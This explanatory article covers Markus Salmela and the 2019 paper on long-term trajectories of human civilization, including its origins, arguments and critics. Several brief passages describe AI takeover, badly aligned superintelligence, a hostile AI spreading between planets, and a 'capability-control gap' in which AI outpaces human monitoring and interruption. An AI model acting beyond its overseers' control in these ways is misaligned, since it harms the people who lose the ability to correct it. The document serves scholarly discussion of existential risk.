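# Markus Salmela and the 2019 paper on the long-term future of civilization

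## Markus Salmela's public record and the 2017 Gothenburg programme

Markus Salmela co-wrote *Long-term trajectories of human civilization* (2019) with Seth Baum, Stuart Armstrong and eleven others for the futures-studies journal *Foresight*. The paper considers the paths civilization could take over its entire future, possibly millions or billions of years, and sorts them into four types: a continuing status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion beyond Earth. It is the only known publication under Salmela's name in the study of existential risk, so any account of Salmela as a researcher depends on this paper and how it came to be written.

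*Guest editorial* (Häggström and Rhodes, 2019) takes its definition of existential risk from a 2002 article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The definition covers any outcome that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It therefore includes a collapse that left survivors but prevented any recovery. Two familiar candidates, global nuclear war and climate catastrophe, both appear in Chalmers University of Technology's *Studier i existentiell risk*.

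Häggström and Rhodes date systematic work on the wider range of such risks to the decade or two before 2019, and treat a 2008 conference in Oxford as a landmark. They write that research since then tends to confirm that, over the next century or so, the dangers people create outweigh natural ones such as asteroid impacts. They also acknowledge that the field was not yet a separate academic discipline, which helps to explain why lawyers, economists, a statistician and people with no university post could all co-author the same paper.

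### Salmela in the record

The journal lists Salmela ninth of the fourteen authors, as "an independent researcher in Umeå, Sweden". The term means someone who does research without a post at a university or research institute, whatever their degrees or training. Baum comes first and the other names are in alphabetical order, from Armstrong to Yampolskiy, so Salmela's position doesn't indicate how much of the paper Salmela wrote.

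Like the journal's author list, other versions give no institution for Salmela. Baum and colleagues' own version of the text has "Independent researcher, Sweden", without the city. The publisher's author list has only Umeå, and the paper's entry in the research database of Chalmers University of Technology, in Gothenburg, has no institution beside his name. A clerical slip is unlikely to explain so consistent a gap, particularly as the other author from Umeå, Timoteus Ekenstedt, gave the university there as an affiliation.

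The public record contains almost nothing else about Salmela. No known source gives Salmela's education, any training in philosophy, or a present occupation. None connects Salmela with the University of Helsinki, so there is no basis for the description "Helsinki philosopher". Searches for the name together with existential risk, with Umeå and its student theses, or with effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, and that overlaps with this field) found only the 2019 paper. Searches for preprints found nothing. Salmela may have written under another name, or in places that search engines index poorly.

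Markus Salmela is a different person from Mikko Salmela, a philosopher of emotion who has a profile on the University of Helsinki's research portal and was an associate professor in Copenhagen from 2020 to 2024. Philosophie.ch's *Mikko Salmela* lists Mikko's works, including the book *True Emotions* and papers on shared and collective emotions.

### The Gothenburg programme

The 2019 paper began at "Existential risk to humanity", a guest researcher programme that ran in Gothenburg from 1 September to 31 October 2017. The Gothenburg Chair Programme for Advanced Studies (GoCAS) organized it. GoCAS is a joint undertaking of Chalmers and the University of Gothenburg that brings together scientists from different fields. Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute within Oxford's philosophy department, was the scientific leader. According to the University of Oxford's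 *Anders Sandberg*, he held the accompanying title of GoCAS Distinguished Chair. Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers, was the chief local organizer.

According to *Researchers take a holistic approach to threats to humanity*, a press release Chalmers University of Technology issued before the programme opened, more than thirty researchers would each spend at least a week in the city. The first week was the busiest. The schedule for 6 September was a full-day disaster planning exercise in which people from universities, government and companies would work through a sudden collapse of world food production. A public workshop with thirteen lectures followed at Chalmers on 7 and 8 September. Anyone could register, and the organizers expected about 80 participants.

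Most of the programme consisted of daily discussion seminars. Häggström (2019), in *Our special issue on existential risk to humanity is now published*, recalls that they were creative and tended to "go on for hours". Sandberg (2017), writing during the programme, gives examples of topics as varied as how to count people who do not yet exist and whether schools should teach existential risk.

Some of the themes Sandberg picked out bear directly on the paper that followed. Participants questioned the assumption, behind many arguments for reducing existential risk, that humanity should aim for as many people and as much value as possible. They asked whether someone who hopes only for a modest future also has reason to prevent extinction. They discussed "suffering risks", possible futures that contain astronomical amounts of suffering, and how to divide effort between preventing those and preventing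 extinction. They also discussed why some complex systems, including human history, are so resilient. Baum and colleagues return to the value of large populations and the weight of suffering when they discuss ethics.

In their acknowledgements, Baum and colleagues trace the paper to a discussion session that Baum led on 9 September 2017, and they thank Catherine Rhodes, Aron Vallinder and Johan Wästlund for comments made there. They place the session at the workshop, but the public workshop had closed the day before, so it was probably a smaller meeting for those who stayed on. Häggström (2018), in *In the long run*, is slightly less specific, writing that the paper grew out of "discussions during" the programme, but he also credits Baum with starting them.

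It is unknown whether Salmela was in Gothenburg. Salmela is not on Sandberg's list of the thirteen workshop speakers, but this is only weak evidence of absence, because five other co-authors did not speak there either, including Häggström, the host. No list of participants has been found for the workshop, the seminars or Baum's session. Registration was open, so Salmela could have attended even without an institutional affiliation. Salmela could also have joined the paper months after the conversation that prompted it and contributed by correspondence.

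### The fourteen authors

The table below gives the affiliations that Baum and colleagues listed in the journal, with departments added from their own version of the paper where the journal omits them. It also marks who spoke at the September workshop, according to Sandberg's list of talks, and who had a second paper in the special issue of *Foresight* that came out of the programme, according to the list published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

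| Author | Affiliation as signed | Workshop talk | Second paper in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth D. Baum | Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, New York | Yes | No |
| Stuart Armstrong | Future of Humanity Institute (philosophy), Oxford | Yes | No |
| Timoteus Ekenstedt | Umeå University | No | No |
| Olle Häggström | Mathematical statistics, Chalmers | No | Yes |
| Robin Hanson | Economics, George Mason University | Yes | No |
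| Karin Kuhlemann | Political science, University College London | Yes | Yes |
| Matthijs M. Maas | Law, University of Copenhagen | No | No |
| James D. Miller | Economics, Smith College | Yes | Yes |
| Markus Salmela | Independent researcher, Umeå | No | No |
| Anders Sandberg | Future of Humanity Institute (philosophy), Oxford | Yes | Yes |
| Kaj Sotala | Foundational Research Institute, Berlin | No | No |
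| Phil Torres | Independent researcher, Washington, DC | Yes | Yes |
| Alexey Turchin | Science for Life Extension Foundation, Moscow | No | Yes |
| Roman V. Yampolskiy | Computer engineering and computer science, Louisville | Yes | Yes |

Salmela was one of five co-authors, out of fourteen, who signed without a university affiliation. Baum, Sotala and Turchin worked for small organizations outside the universities, and Torres, like Salmela, was independent. (The authors' own version puts Torres in Canada instead of Washington.) Salmela differs from the others in how little else there is to go on. Ten of the co-authors lectured at the workshop or published a second paper in the special issue, so a reader can compare the joint text with another talk or paper of theirs from about the same time. Ekenstedt, Maas, Salmela and Sotala did neither, but all of them except Salmela had an institution,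 which gives a reader a place to start looking for their work.

The affiliations are those of 2018 and 2019 and are no guide to where any of these people work now.

### From discussion to special issue

The group took about seven months to turn Baum's session into a manuscript. The journal lists 16 April, 23 June and 26 July 2018 for the paper without labelling them. In the usual order, these would be the dates of submission, revision and acceptance. On 9 August, Häggström announced on a personal blog that the paper was out, and a press release appeared the same month. *Foresight* published the article online on 11 February 2019 and in print on 11 March 2019, in volume 21, number 1, pages 53 to 83. The paper can therefore reasonably be dated to 2018 or to 2019, the year of journal publication.

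Two anonymous reviewers assessed the paper before publication, and Jacob Haqq-Misra, who had earlier written with Baum, commented on a draft. The reviewers matter somewhat more than usual because the people involved had overlapping roles. Häggström co-wrote the paper and was one of the two guest editors of the issue that carried it. The other guest editor, Catherine Rhodes of CSER, had spoken at the workshop and commented at Baum's session. Such overlap is hard to avoid when a special issue comes from a single programme in a small field.

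The issue has the same title as the programme and collects ten peer-reviewed papers on research that participants had either carried out or discussed in detail in Gothenburg. Häggström and Rhodes are careful to include both possibilities, which is another reason not to treat publication in the issue as proof that someone took part in the programme.

Torres opens with a survey that groups the century's main existential risks under environmental degradation, the spread of increasingly powerful weapons, and artificial intelligence. Kuhlemann objects to the field's focus on sudden, dramatic disasters and argues that slow, "unsexy" risks, with overpopulation at their core, deserve more attention. In the two practical papers, Turchin and Brian Green examine islands as refuges after a global catastrophe, and David Denkenberger and three colleagues work out the price of foods that need no sunlight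 and how many lives they could save if smoke or dust darkened the sky for years.

Sandberg's own paper examines what happens to control and decision-making when computation speeds up drastically. Miller argues that two existential risks can be better than one if they counteract each other. The example pairs the danger of a badly aligned superintelligent machine with the danger that some late obstacle destroys nearly every civilization, which is one proposed explanation for why no sign of other civilizations has been found. The last three papers are about artificial intelligence and disagree with one another. Yampolskiy draws lessons from earlier failures of AI systems, and Häggström examines how far anyone could predict the goals of a superintelligent machine. Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue that a very rapid machine takeover is less plausible than much of the field supposes.

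Of the nine other papers, seven have at least one of the trajectories paper's fourteen authors, but none has Salmela. The trajectories paper is Salmela's only recorded collaboration with any of the other thirteen, and it contains the only arguments publicly made under Salmela's name.

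## What the 2019 paper argues

Demographers, economists and political scientists who study the future mostly look a few decades ahead, often by extending current trends. Baum and colleagues compare this to the joke about a drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. They want the study of much longer timescales to become its own field, in which researchers ask which futures are possible and how much those futures should count in decisions made now.

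### Definitions and the unlabelled axis

A long-term trajectory is the path human civilization takes over the whole future period in which it could exist. "Human civilization" here means any civilization that traces back to the present human population, whether its members are genetic descendants of *Homo sapiens*, engineered organisms or non-biological beings such as robots. Baum and colleagues define the term this broadly because genetic drift will probably turn humanity's descendants into another species over very long periods anyway, and they don't want to keep asking whether a civilization is still human.

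Under this definition, human civilization would continue if robots built by people carried on after *Homo sapiens* went extinct. Salmela and his co-authors do not explore this consequence. In discussing catastrophes, they treat extinction as the point at which population, production and quality of life all fall to zero, except in a footnote on machines that might keep an economy running. "Extinction" in their argument therefore has to mean the end of humanity without successors.

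Nearly all the paper's graphs have time on the horizontal axis and no label on the vertical axis. The curve represents an unspecified measure of civilization's total size. The paper leaves the measure open because ethical theories differ on what to count, and because familiar measures may stop making sense. Economic output, or even a head count, might mean little in a civilization of digital minds, for example. A graph of average welfare or inequality could also look quite different from a graph of total size. Some measures, such as quality of life, can drop below zero.

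A blank vertical axis suits a group of authors who disagree about ethics, but it means readers can't use the graphs to work out how much better one future is than another. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord treats the 2019 graphs as a way to illustrate qualitative scenarios and puts value on the vertical axis instead. If the height of the curve is the value produced per year, the area under it is the value of the whole future, and the value of an action is the difference between the areas with and without it. This only works if value can be assigned to particular times and added up, which not every ethical theory accepts.

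The four types of trajectory can overlap, as when a new technology leads to a catastrophe or to the settlement of other planets.

### Why the status quo is unlikely to last

In a status quo trajectory, civilization continues without radical change in its condition or underlying trends, so people today would still recognize its important features. Civilization can still grow in this trajectory. Baum and colleagues use United Nations projections that give a 95% probability of a world population between roughly 9.5 and 13.5 billion in 2100, and they would count any population in that range as the status quo.

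Salmela and his coauthors doubt that the status quo can continue into the distant future. The Sun is growing warmer and larger, and will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years. Even before then, major extinction events have been frequent enough in Earth's history that the present civilization would probably not last a billion years. Farming and industry each transformed civilization, and the present speed of technological and social change suggests to them that another transformation will come relatively soon. They admit that they may be underestimating how durable the status quo is, but think they are at least as likely to be overestimating it, because no one has lived under anything else.

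The Sun sets a firm deadline, but it rules out only a status quo that lasts for hundreds of millions of years. The claim that the status quo will end much sooner depends on a few past transformations, a judgement about current trends, and the definition of "status quo". Salmela and his coauthors acknowledge that a steady acceleration could count as continuity, which would make the status quo harder to dismiss.

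### After a catastrophe

Extinction is the simplest catastrophe trajectory to draw. Its possible causes include nuclear war, an asteroid or comet impact, a supervolcano, global warming, runaway artificial intelligence and a physics experiment gone wrong. Baum and colleagues are persuaded by an earlier study in which Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor concluded that it is difficult for a chain of disasters to kill everyone unless one of them would be enough by itself. They therefore devote most of their analysis to survivors.

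In the first years, food and water matter most. If supply systems failed, subsistence farmers and hunter-gatherers, now among the world's poorest people, might be among the best off. People in bunkers and purpose-built refuges would also have an advantage, and others could use libraries to learn how to purify water and grow food. Survivors would then have to be numerous enough, and close enough together, to produce further generations. Published estimates of the smallest viable human population range from 150 to 40,000. Bands of perhaps 70 people may have first settled the Americas and Polynesia, which suggests a minimum of about 100 to 500 in a favourable environment. A group that small might still die out from disease, disaster or internal conflict, particularly on a remote island with no room to expand.

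Whether survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild depends first on farming. Warm periods between ice ages come about every 100,000 years and last about 15,000. People have had roughly modern mental abilities for 250,000 to 300,000 years, but they began farming only in the present warm period, which has an unusually stable climate. Since three warm periods have occurred in the past 300,000 years, Baum and colleagues suggest as a starting estimate that one in three is suitable for farming, but warn that the data are too sparse for a reliable conclusion. Greenhouse gas emissions could prolong the current warm period by about 30,000 to 500,000 years, but deserts and disease might hold survivors back in a hotter world. The researchers can't tell whether emissions would help or hinder a return to farming. Overall, they consider farming fairly likely to survive a catastrophe and much less likely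 to disappear for good.

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" is more pessimistic about the recovery of industry. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, and then spread. China, Greece, India and Rome had advanced farming societies with large trading networks but never industrialized on their own, so Britain's industrialization may have needed an unusual combination of conditions. Survivors would also find the most accessible fossil fuels and ores already gone. But they could use wind and water power, salvage refined metal from ruined cities, and see from the ruins that industry is possible. The paper gives roughly equal chances to the recovery of industry and to its permanent loss, and tentatively predicts that each successive civilization would be smaller than the last.

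These estimates are sketched curves without numbers, and the authors drew the farming curve by hand to emphasize how tentative it is. The evidence is thin because it consists of a single history. Even so, much of the argument about priorities depends on the contrast between farming and industry.

### Transforming technologies

A technological transformation goes beyond the steady progress that a status quo trajectory would bring. Baum and colleagues discuss three technologies that might cause one. Atomically precise manufacturing, which would assemble products atom by atom, could make both goods and weapons abundant, though some scientists doubt that it is feasible. Biotechnology could produce people, or new kinds of beings, with much greater physical and mental abilities. AI might exceed humans in intellect, in power to change the world, or both.

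Salmela and his coauthors wrote in 2018 that AI was still modest compared with what some researchers expected. They wrote that a far more capable system could solve many of civilization's problems or cause mass destruction, depending on its design. The technologies might also combine. A detailed computer emulation of a human brain would be a form of AI, and people who had "uploaded" their minds might experience thousands of years in a few calendar years.

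Disasters caused by these technologies could be worse than natural ones, and so more likely to end in extinction or the loss of farming and industry. But for a given level of damage, the authors expect the aftermath to look much the same whatever the cause. They make one exception, for futures in which life as a whole is worse than no experience at all, which would put the curve below zero. Their test is whether a person would, other things equal, rather be unconscious, and they think present human life is easily better than that. But a small group in control of powerful technology could enslave everyone else, and an AI built to make people feel better could make them feel worse because its designers had missed some subtlety of human psychology.

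The paper argues that a good outcome on Earth could far exceed the status quo, perhaps even by replacing humanity with something better, a suggestion it calls controversial. Earth's fixed mass and fixed supply of sunlight would still limit that outcome. Because Earth will not remain habitable, a transformed civilization that stayed there would end at about the same time as an untransformed one.

### What limits expansion into space

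Outposts that depend on supplies from Earth would make almost no difference to the long-term trajectory, since they would fail when the civilization supplying them did. A few self-sufficient colonies on Mars, or on a large moon such as Ganymede, might outlast Earth but would extend the trajectory only at a small scale. Civilization would become much larger if colonies grew and founded other colonies. Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that 22% of Sun-like stars have Earth-like planets, which would give the galaxy billions to tens of billions of places to settle.

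A civilization spreading outwards at a fixed top speed fills at most a sphere, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. If each unit of space already yields as much value as it can, total value can grow only as the cube of time. This is slower than the exponential growth that would result if each colony founded new ones at a steady rate.

"Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization" describes four patterns of growth: exponential growth for ever, growth up to a maximum size, and growth up to a certain date followed by either a level stretch or a crash. It argues that some version of the crash is most likely in the end, because all stars will have stopped shining in about 100 trillion years and proton decay may end matter in its present form in about 10³⁶ years. Regions settled earlier would probably fill up long before then. Populations might then compete for resources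 and spend them on defence and conquest, which would shrink civilization. Space is also less hospitable than Earth and might favour oppressive governments, so expansion could increase misery as well as welfare.

The paper also includes a delayed version of each pattern. Delay lowers the long-term curve in every case except growth up to a maximum size, where the delayed curve eventually reaches the same level.

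### Five candidate priorities

Baum and colleagues connect these futures with present decisions by adopting time-neutral total utilitarianism, the view that what matters is total welfare, with all welfare counting equally whenever it occurs. They then list five claims about what should take priority. The conditions below come from both the passage that introduces the claims and the paper's conclusion.

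| Claim | What to prioritize | When the claim would hold |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | Preventing human extinction | People can affect the risk, and lesser catastrophes would not change the long-term trajectory |
| (B) | Preventing the permanent loss of advanced civilization | People can affect the risk, and survivors would be unlikely to recover |
| (C) | Speeding up technological breakthroughs and ensuring that they improve welfare | People can influence breakthroughs, which can arrive before a catastrophe |
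| (D) | Speeding up space settlement and ensuring that it improves welfare | People can influence settlement, which can begin before a catastrophe or a technological breakthrough |
| (E) | Improving welfare in the near term | Present actions make no significant difference to catastrophes, breakthroughs or settlement |

Earlier writers had mostly supported (A) or (B). The paper's clearest conclusion is that (A) may be false and (B) true. If survivors of a collapse might never rebuild industry, or might rebuild it too late to expand as far into space, a catastrophe that spares some people could still ruin the long-term future. Preventing extinction would then not automatically take priority over preventing other very bad outcomes. The paper doesn't rank (C) and (D) against the others. Opportunities to influence technology or settlement make such work worth considering, but they don't show that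 it deserves priority.

They reject (E) because people do have many opportunities to affect the long term. But when they introduce (E), they give a second possible reason for it, that nobody understands the long-term effects of present decisions well enough to act on them. They leave that reason out when they restate (E) in their conclusion, and so answer only part of the case for it. The second reason deserved a reply, since their own discussion of greenhouse gases describes a large present-day influence whose effect on recovery they can't determine.

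### How the choice depends on ethics

A total utilitarian has reason to want a large population living good lives for as long as possible. Someone who cares about average welfare has much less interest in population size, and would see no benefit in settling billions of extra planets where life was no better than on Earth. Baum and colleagues also mention theories that give priority to the worst off, for which inequality matters more than population size, and theories in which humanity's survival and flourishing matter but greater numbers don't. Someone who holds this last view could care a great deal about (A) and (B) but very little about (D), except as insurance.

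Views about time matter just as much. Anyone who discounts future welfare, giving it less weight the later it comes, has less reason to look beyond (E). Others think that only existing people count. Bostrom (2003) considers a related view, on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist or will exist, and preventing extinction gains no value from the happy lives it would make possible. On this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life, on average, from each of the six billion people alive at the time. That would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it would be important but would not outweigh everything else. If some people alive now could live to benefit from space settlement, the same view would favour speed, and so bring (C) and (D) forward.

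On some theories that give greater weight to suffering, the authors note, humanity's survival and growth could be bad rather than good if they greatly increased suffering. Sotala, one of the authors, had already developed this point with Gloor in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They score a mostly happy life +1, a life that never begins 0 and a mostly unhappy life −1, so if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the total is worse than if nobody had existed. A classical utilitarian might accept such a period if it led to a larger number of happy lives later, while someone who thinks that happiness can't make up for extreme suffering would not. Because people will disagree about this trade-off, Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of extinction or of vast suffering without increasing the other.

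Baum and colleagues consider it plausible that the world's total welfare is already negative if animals are included. They cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them after lives in factory farms. If total welfare is negative, a long continuation of the status quo would keep it negative unless something like meat grown without animals replaced the farms.

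### A worked example

The calculation that follows is an illustration and does not come from the 2019 paper. Suppose that civilization produces little value until it settles space, then produces the same amount every year until a fixed end date a billion years from now. A century's delay removes 100 of those billion years:

100 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 10,000,000

Extinction now would lose all of the future's value, so raising its probability by one in ten million causes the same expected loss as a century's delay. On these assumptions, a time-neutral total utilitarian should accept the delay if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than one in ten million.

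Bostrom had made a similar comparison in 2003, when he judged that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years (1% of a billion years). In Ord's version, the future lasts a million years, and reaching every stage of it one year sooner is worth about as much as raising the chance of near-term survival by one in a million.

The result depends heavily on the fixed end date. If civilization instead ends because of something it invents at a certain stage of development, a delay also postpones that invention, and civilization still gets its full run of productive years. A century's delay then loses no value and, as Ord shows, may even add a hundred years at the present level of value.

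The loss from delay also depends on how value grows. If the end date is again fixed and value per year grows as the cube of time, as the sphere argument suggests, the total grows as the fourth power of the time available. A century's delay then reduces the total by about four ten-millionths, which barely changes the comparison. If value instead doubled every century until the end, the same delay would halve the total and be as bad as a 50% chance of extinction. But a billion years would contain ten million doublings, far more than any finite region could support, and Ord also doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long.

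Discounting is a more realistic reason to change the answer, because people do defend it. At a discount rate of 1% a year, welfare a century away counts for about 37% as much as welfare now. If value stays constant over time, a century's delay loses about 63% of the discounted total, and speed becomes far more important relative to safety.

The original assumptions also help with the choice between (A) and (B). A collapse that delayed expansion by 100,000 years, about one full ice-age cycle, would reduce the total by one ten-thousandth. A 1% chance that survivors never recovered would reduce the expected total by a hundred times as much. Baum and colleagues cite both delay and failed recovery in support of (B), but on these figures nearly all the support comes from the risk of failed recovery, and their argument for that risk depends on an uncertain reading of how industry began.

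### Whose views these are

Baum and colleagues stress, both when they introduce time-neutral total utilitarianism and again at the end, that they use it as an example and do not endorse it. In footnote 7 they add that some of them "disagree with this view," but they don't say who or how many. The footnote concerns only the ethical theory. For the empirical judgements, such as the poor prospects for industry after a collapse, they write "we" throughout and record no disagreement, though the fourteen authors may have differed in how confident they were.

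Nothing in the full text shows who wrote which part. The acknowledgements credit Melissa Thomas-Baum with help on the graphics but don't credit any author with a particular section. Häggström lists all the authors in his announcement of the paper but doesn't say who did what, and the parts of the press release he reproduces quote only Baum, Yampolskiy and Sandberg.

The reference list includes earlier work by ten of the fourteen authors, which is a weak clue to who wrote what. Hanson might have contributed to the lines on brain emulation, for example, and Sotala to those on suffering. The list has nothing by Ekenstedt, Kuhlemann, Salmela or Torres. Salmela may have worked on any part of the text, and may have been among those who accepted total utilitarianism or those who rejected it. Authors may also have changed their views since 2019. In *Against longtermism*, Torres writes as "a former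 longtermist", someone who once believed that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

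## How the paper was received and challenged, 2018 to 2026

### The press release and the BBC

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), the think tank that Baum directed, announced the paper in August 2018. In its press release, GCRI called for "the dedicated study" of long-term trajectories and quoted Baum, Sandberg and Yampolskiy. In *New paper*, Sotala reposted a paragraph that Häggström had left out. That paragraph also names Häggström, Hanson and Kuhlemann. The two extracts single out six of the fourteen authors, and Salmela appears only in the accompanying full author lists.

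The release states that humanity's success or failure depends "on what people do today". This is a stronger claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which states only that some current actions "may be able to affect" the long-term trajectory. GCRI's newsletter that month was closer to the paper's main argument. It highlighted the fate of catastrophe survivors as a major issue, because how well they fare affects what people today should focus on.

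The paper's few early readers were friendly. A reader of the announcement on the discussion site LessWrong called the paper "amazingly comprehensive and useful" and wanted a video version to show others. A Swedish commenter on Häggström's blog wanted universities to take up and teach such work, but warned that the subject could become too broad to manage and that people would struggle to agree on its ethical and ideological questions.

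The paper reached a much larger audience in early 2019 through Richard Fisher's BBC article "The perils of short-termism: Civilisation's greatest threat". Baum wrote in a Global Catastrophic Risk Institute note, *BBC On Short-Termism And Long-Term Trajectories*, that Fisher discussed the paper in detail and included all four types of trajectory. Fisher also commissioned a series of essays on long-term thinking for BBC Future. In his essay for the series, Baum drew on the paper to argue that people should judge catastrophes by their effect on the distant future as well as on those alive at the time. Sandberg and Luke Kemp, who later became a prominent critic of the field, also wrote for the series.

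### Citations and later uses

Researchers have cited the paper a moderate number of times. An April 2024 copy of Exaly's *Seth D Baum publications by year* lists 44 citations for it, compared with 57 for Baum's 2020 paper on social choice ethics in AI and 8 for another paper he published that year. The University of Copenhagen's undated entry for the paper lists 10 citations in Scopus, which covers a narrower set of publications. Neither figure is current for late 2026.

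Ord, as already described, borrowed the graphs and put value on their vertical axis. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take two distinctions from the paper. The first is between the end of *Homo sapiens* and the end of humanity's future, which could continue if successors carried civilization on. They class biological extinction as existential only if they assume it would also destroy humanity's prospects, and they require anyone who counts successors to define continuity. Baum and colleagues had defined it by descent, counting any civilization that traces back to the present human population.

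The second distinction is between a catastrophe and its permanent consequences. Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of an existential outcome that follows an AI-related catastrophe as

p × (1 − Q)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. With invented figures of 10% for p and 80% for Q, the result is 2%. Halving p would reduce it to 1%, and so would raising Q to 90%. The 2019 discussion of farming and industry is, in these terms, an attempt to estimate part of Q. Sienicki and Sienicki add a warning that applies to it: even a society that has failed to recover for centuries has not thereby shown that recovery is impossible.

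They also add a separate term for existential outcomes that occur without a preceding catastrophe. For example, people might remain numerous and prosperous while gradually and permanently losing any real influence over where civilization goes. Most of the 2019 curves are based on civilization's total size, which might not show this loss at all.

*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) takes up a closely related problem, using 200 computer simulations of each of several scenarios over 1,000 years, with randomly varied parameters. Two scenarios, "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden", produced no collapses. "Sword of Damocles" averaged about 4.5 collapses and "Big Brother" nearly 10, with the first typically coming before year 210. Such models allow for repeated collapse and recovery, which Baum and colleagues could only sketch. The results depend on what the modellers assume about each scenario,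 so they don't settle how likely real survivors would be to rebuild.

### AI and the technological transformation trajectory

AI has advanced far beyond the modest systems that Baum and colleagues described in 2018, so a technological transformation trajectory is now a more immediate possibility. Their choice of AI as one of three technologies to examine looks well judged. Which trajectory follows depends on more than capability, and Sienicki and Sienicki also consider how freely a system can act, what it has access to, how long it can keep operating and how good the safeguards are. They describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can understand, monitor and interrupt. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control, though existing safeguards may still have enough margin. The same advance could lead to the good transformation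 that Baum and colleagues hoped for or to one of the catastrophes they described. Salmela has no known published opinion on these developments.

### A separate field or a part of longtermism

The paper's questions became part of existential risk research and longtermism, and the separate field that the press release called for does not seem to have formed. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill published a formal philosophical defence of longtermism in 2021, and MacAskill defended it for a popular audience in *What We Owe the Future* in 2022. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists the paper among its own research.

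The four types did not become standard vocabulary even within effective altruism. The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, opens its topic page on the long-term future with an older classification by Bostrom, which includes early extinction, a technological plateau and recurrent collapse. Some research centres have meanwhile moved towards studying global systems and become less interested in the ethics of the far future. Baum, the lead author, has kept working on the original questions. *Earth-cosmos binary* (2026), listed on his publications page, proposes what humanity should do with the cosmos if it gets the chance.

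Absorption into longtermism brought the paper's reasoning under the same criticism as the rest of that literature.

### Thorstad's objection to the arithmetic

In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad identifies three errors in published estimates used to claim that even a tiny reduction in existential risk has enormous value. Thorstad is criticizing a style of calculation that Bostrom helped to establish, rather than the trajectories paper itself. Baum and colleagues give no such estimate, but they share the idea that extinction is so bad because it would remove all future generations.

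One error is to mistake cumulative risk for per-period risk. Cumulative risk is the chance that disaster strikes at any time in the whole future, while per-period risk is the chance that it strikes in a given stretch, such as a century. A billion years contains ten million centuries, and humanity would have to survive every one of them. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of lasting the full billion years is

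(1 − r)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰

For civilization to have even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting a billion years, r, the risk per century, can be no higher than about 1.4 in a million. An action that makes only the present century safer can't lower the risk in later centuries to that level, so it is a mistake to claim that the action even slightly raises the chance of a billion-year future.

Estimates also go wrong by ignoring background risk, the danger that remains after an action has done its work. Suppose that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, and that the risk r never changes. The expected value of the future is then

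v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

An action that removes a fraction f of this century's risk, and changes nothing afterwards, increases this total by exactly fv. Removing all of the century's risk is therefore worth v, the value of a single century. The size of r makes no difference, because a higher r means more risk to remove now but also a shorter expected future to save.

The remaining error, found in some estimates, is to assume that the future will hold as many people as Earth, or the reachable part of space, could support. Population could level off or fall long before that limit because people chose to have few children. A future with fewer people contains less total welfare, so its loss would matter less to a total utilitarian.

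Background risk has a large effect on the trade-off between speed and safety. In the worked example with a fixed end date a billion years away, a century's delay was worth accepting in return for a one-in-ten-million cut in extinction risk. With a constant risk of 1% a century, the expected future shrinks to 99 centuries, and the delay breaks even only if it removes the whole of the present century's risk. The required reduction is then a full percentage point, 100,000 times as large. (These figures are an illustration and are not Thorstad's.)

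This objection weakens priority (A), preventing extinction, which Baum and colleagues trace to Carl Sagan, Derek Parfit, Yew-Kwang Ng and Jason Matheny, who all argued from the loss of future generations. If the risk stays near 1% a century, most of those generations would probably never have lived anyway. The objection weakens priority (B), preventing the permanent loss of advanced civilization, for the same reason, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two. It most helps the case for (E), near-term welfare, because work on it no longer has to compete with a billion years of value.

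Defenders of (A) can reply that risk won't stay constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is in unusual danger now because it acquired very destructive technologies before learning to manage them, and the danger will become very low if humanity survives this period. If the risk dropped after this century to one in a million per century, the expected future would be about a million centuries long, and each percentage point of risk removed now would add about 10,000 centuries to it. Sandberg similarly assumed that most of history is still to come when he said in the press release that humanity is "at the dawn of history".

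The reply works only if the fall in risk is steep and lasting, and Thorstad doubts the arguments for expecting one. Space settlement could cause such a fall, since an asteroid or a nuclear war on one planet would spare the others. It would give less protection against a hostile AI that could travel between planets. Baum and colleagues offer little evidence of a coming safe period and expect new technologies to make some disasters worse. The case for giving (A) overwhelming priority therefore depends on a prediction that their paper does not establish. Preventing extinction in the next century could still be very important for the people who would be alive to suffer it.

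### Cremer and Kemp on whose values count

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticize the field they worked in. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism (the project of enhancing human beings through technology), total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) restates much of their argument in a broader and more hostile attack on speculation about AI.

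Their argument starts from the definition of existential risk. To decide whether an event would destroy humanity's potential, a researcher needs a view of what humanity ought to become, and people disagree about that. Cremer and Kemp, as Grba reports them, describe a field in which this judgement is made largely by white men from wealthy Western countries, working at well-funded institutions. Calculations of expected value, which multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, don't remove the problem, because researchers still choose what to value and have little basis for the probabilities of unprecedented events.

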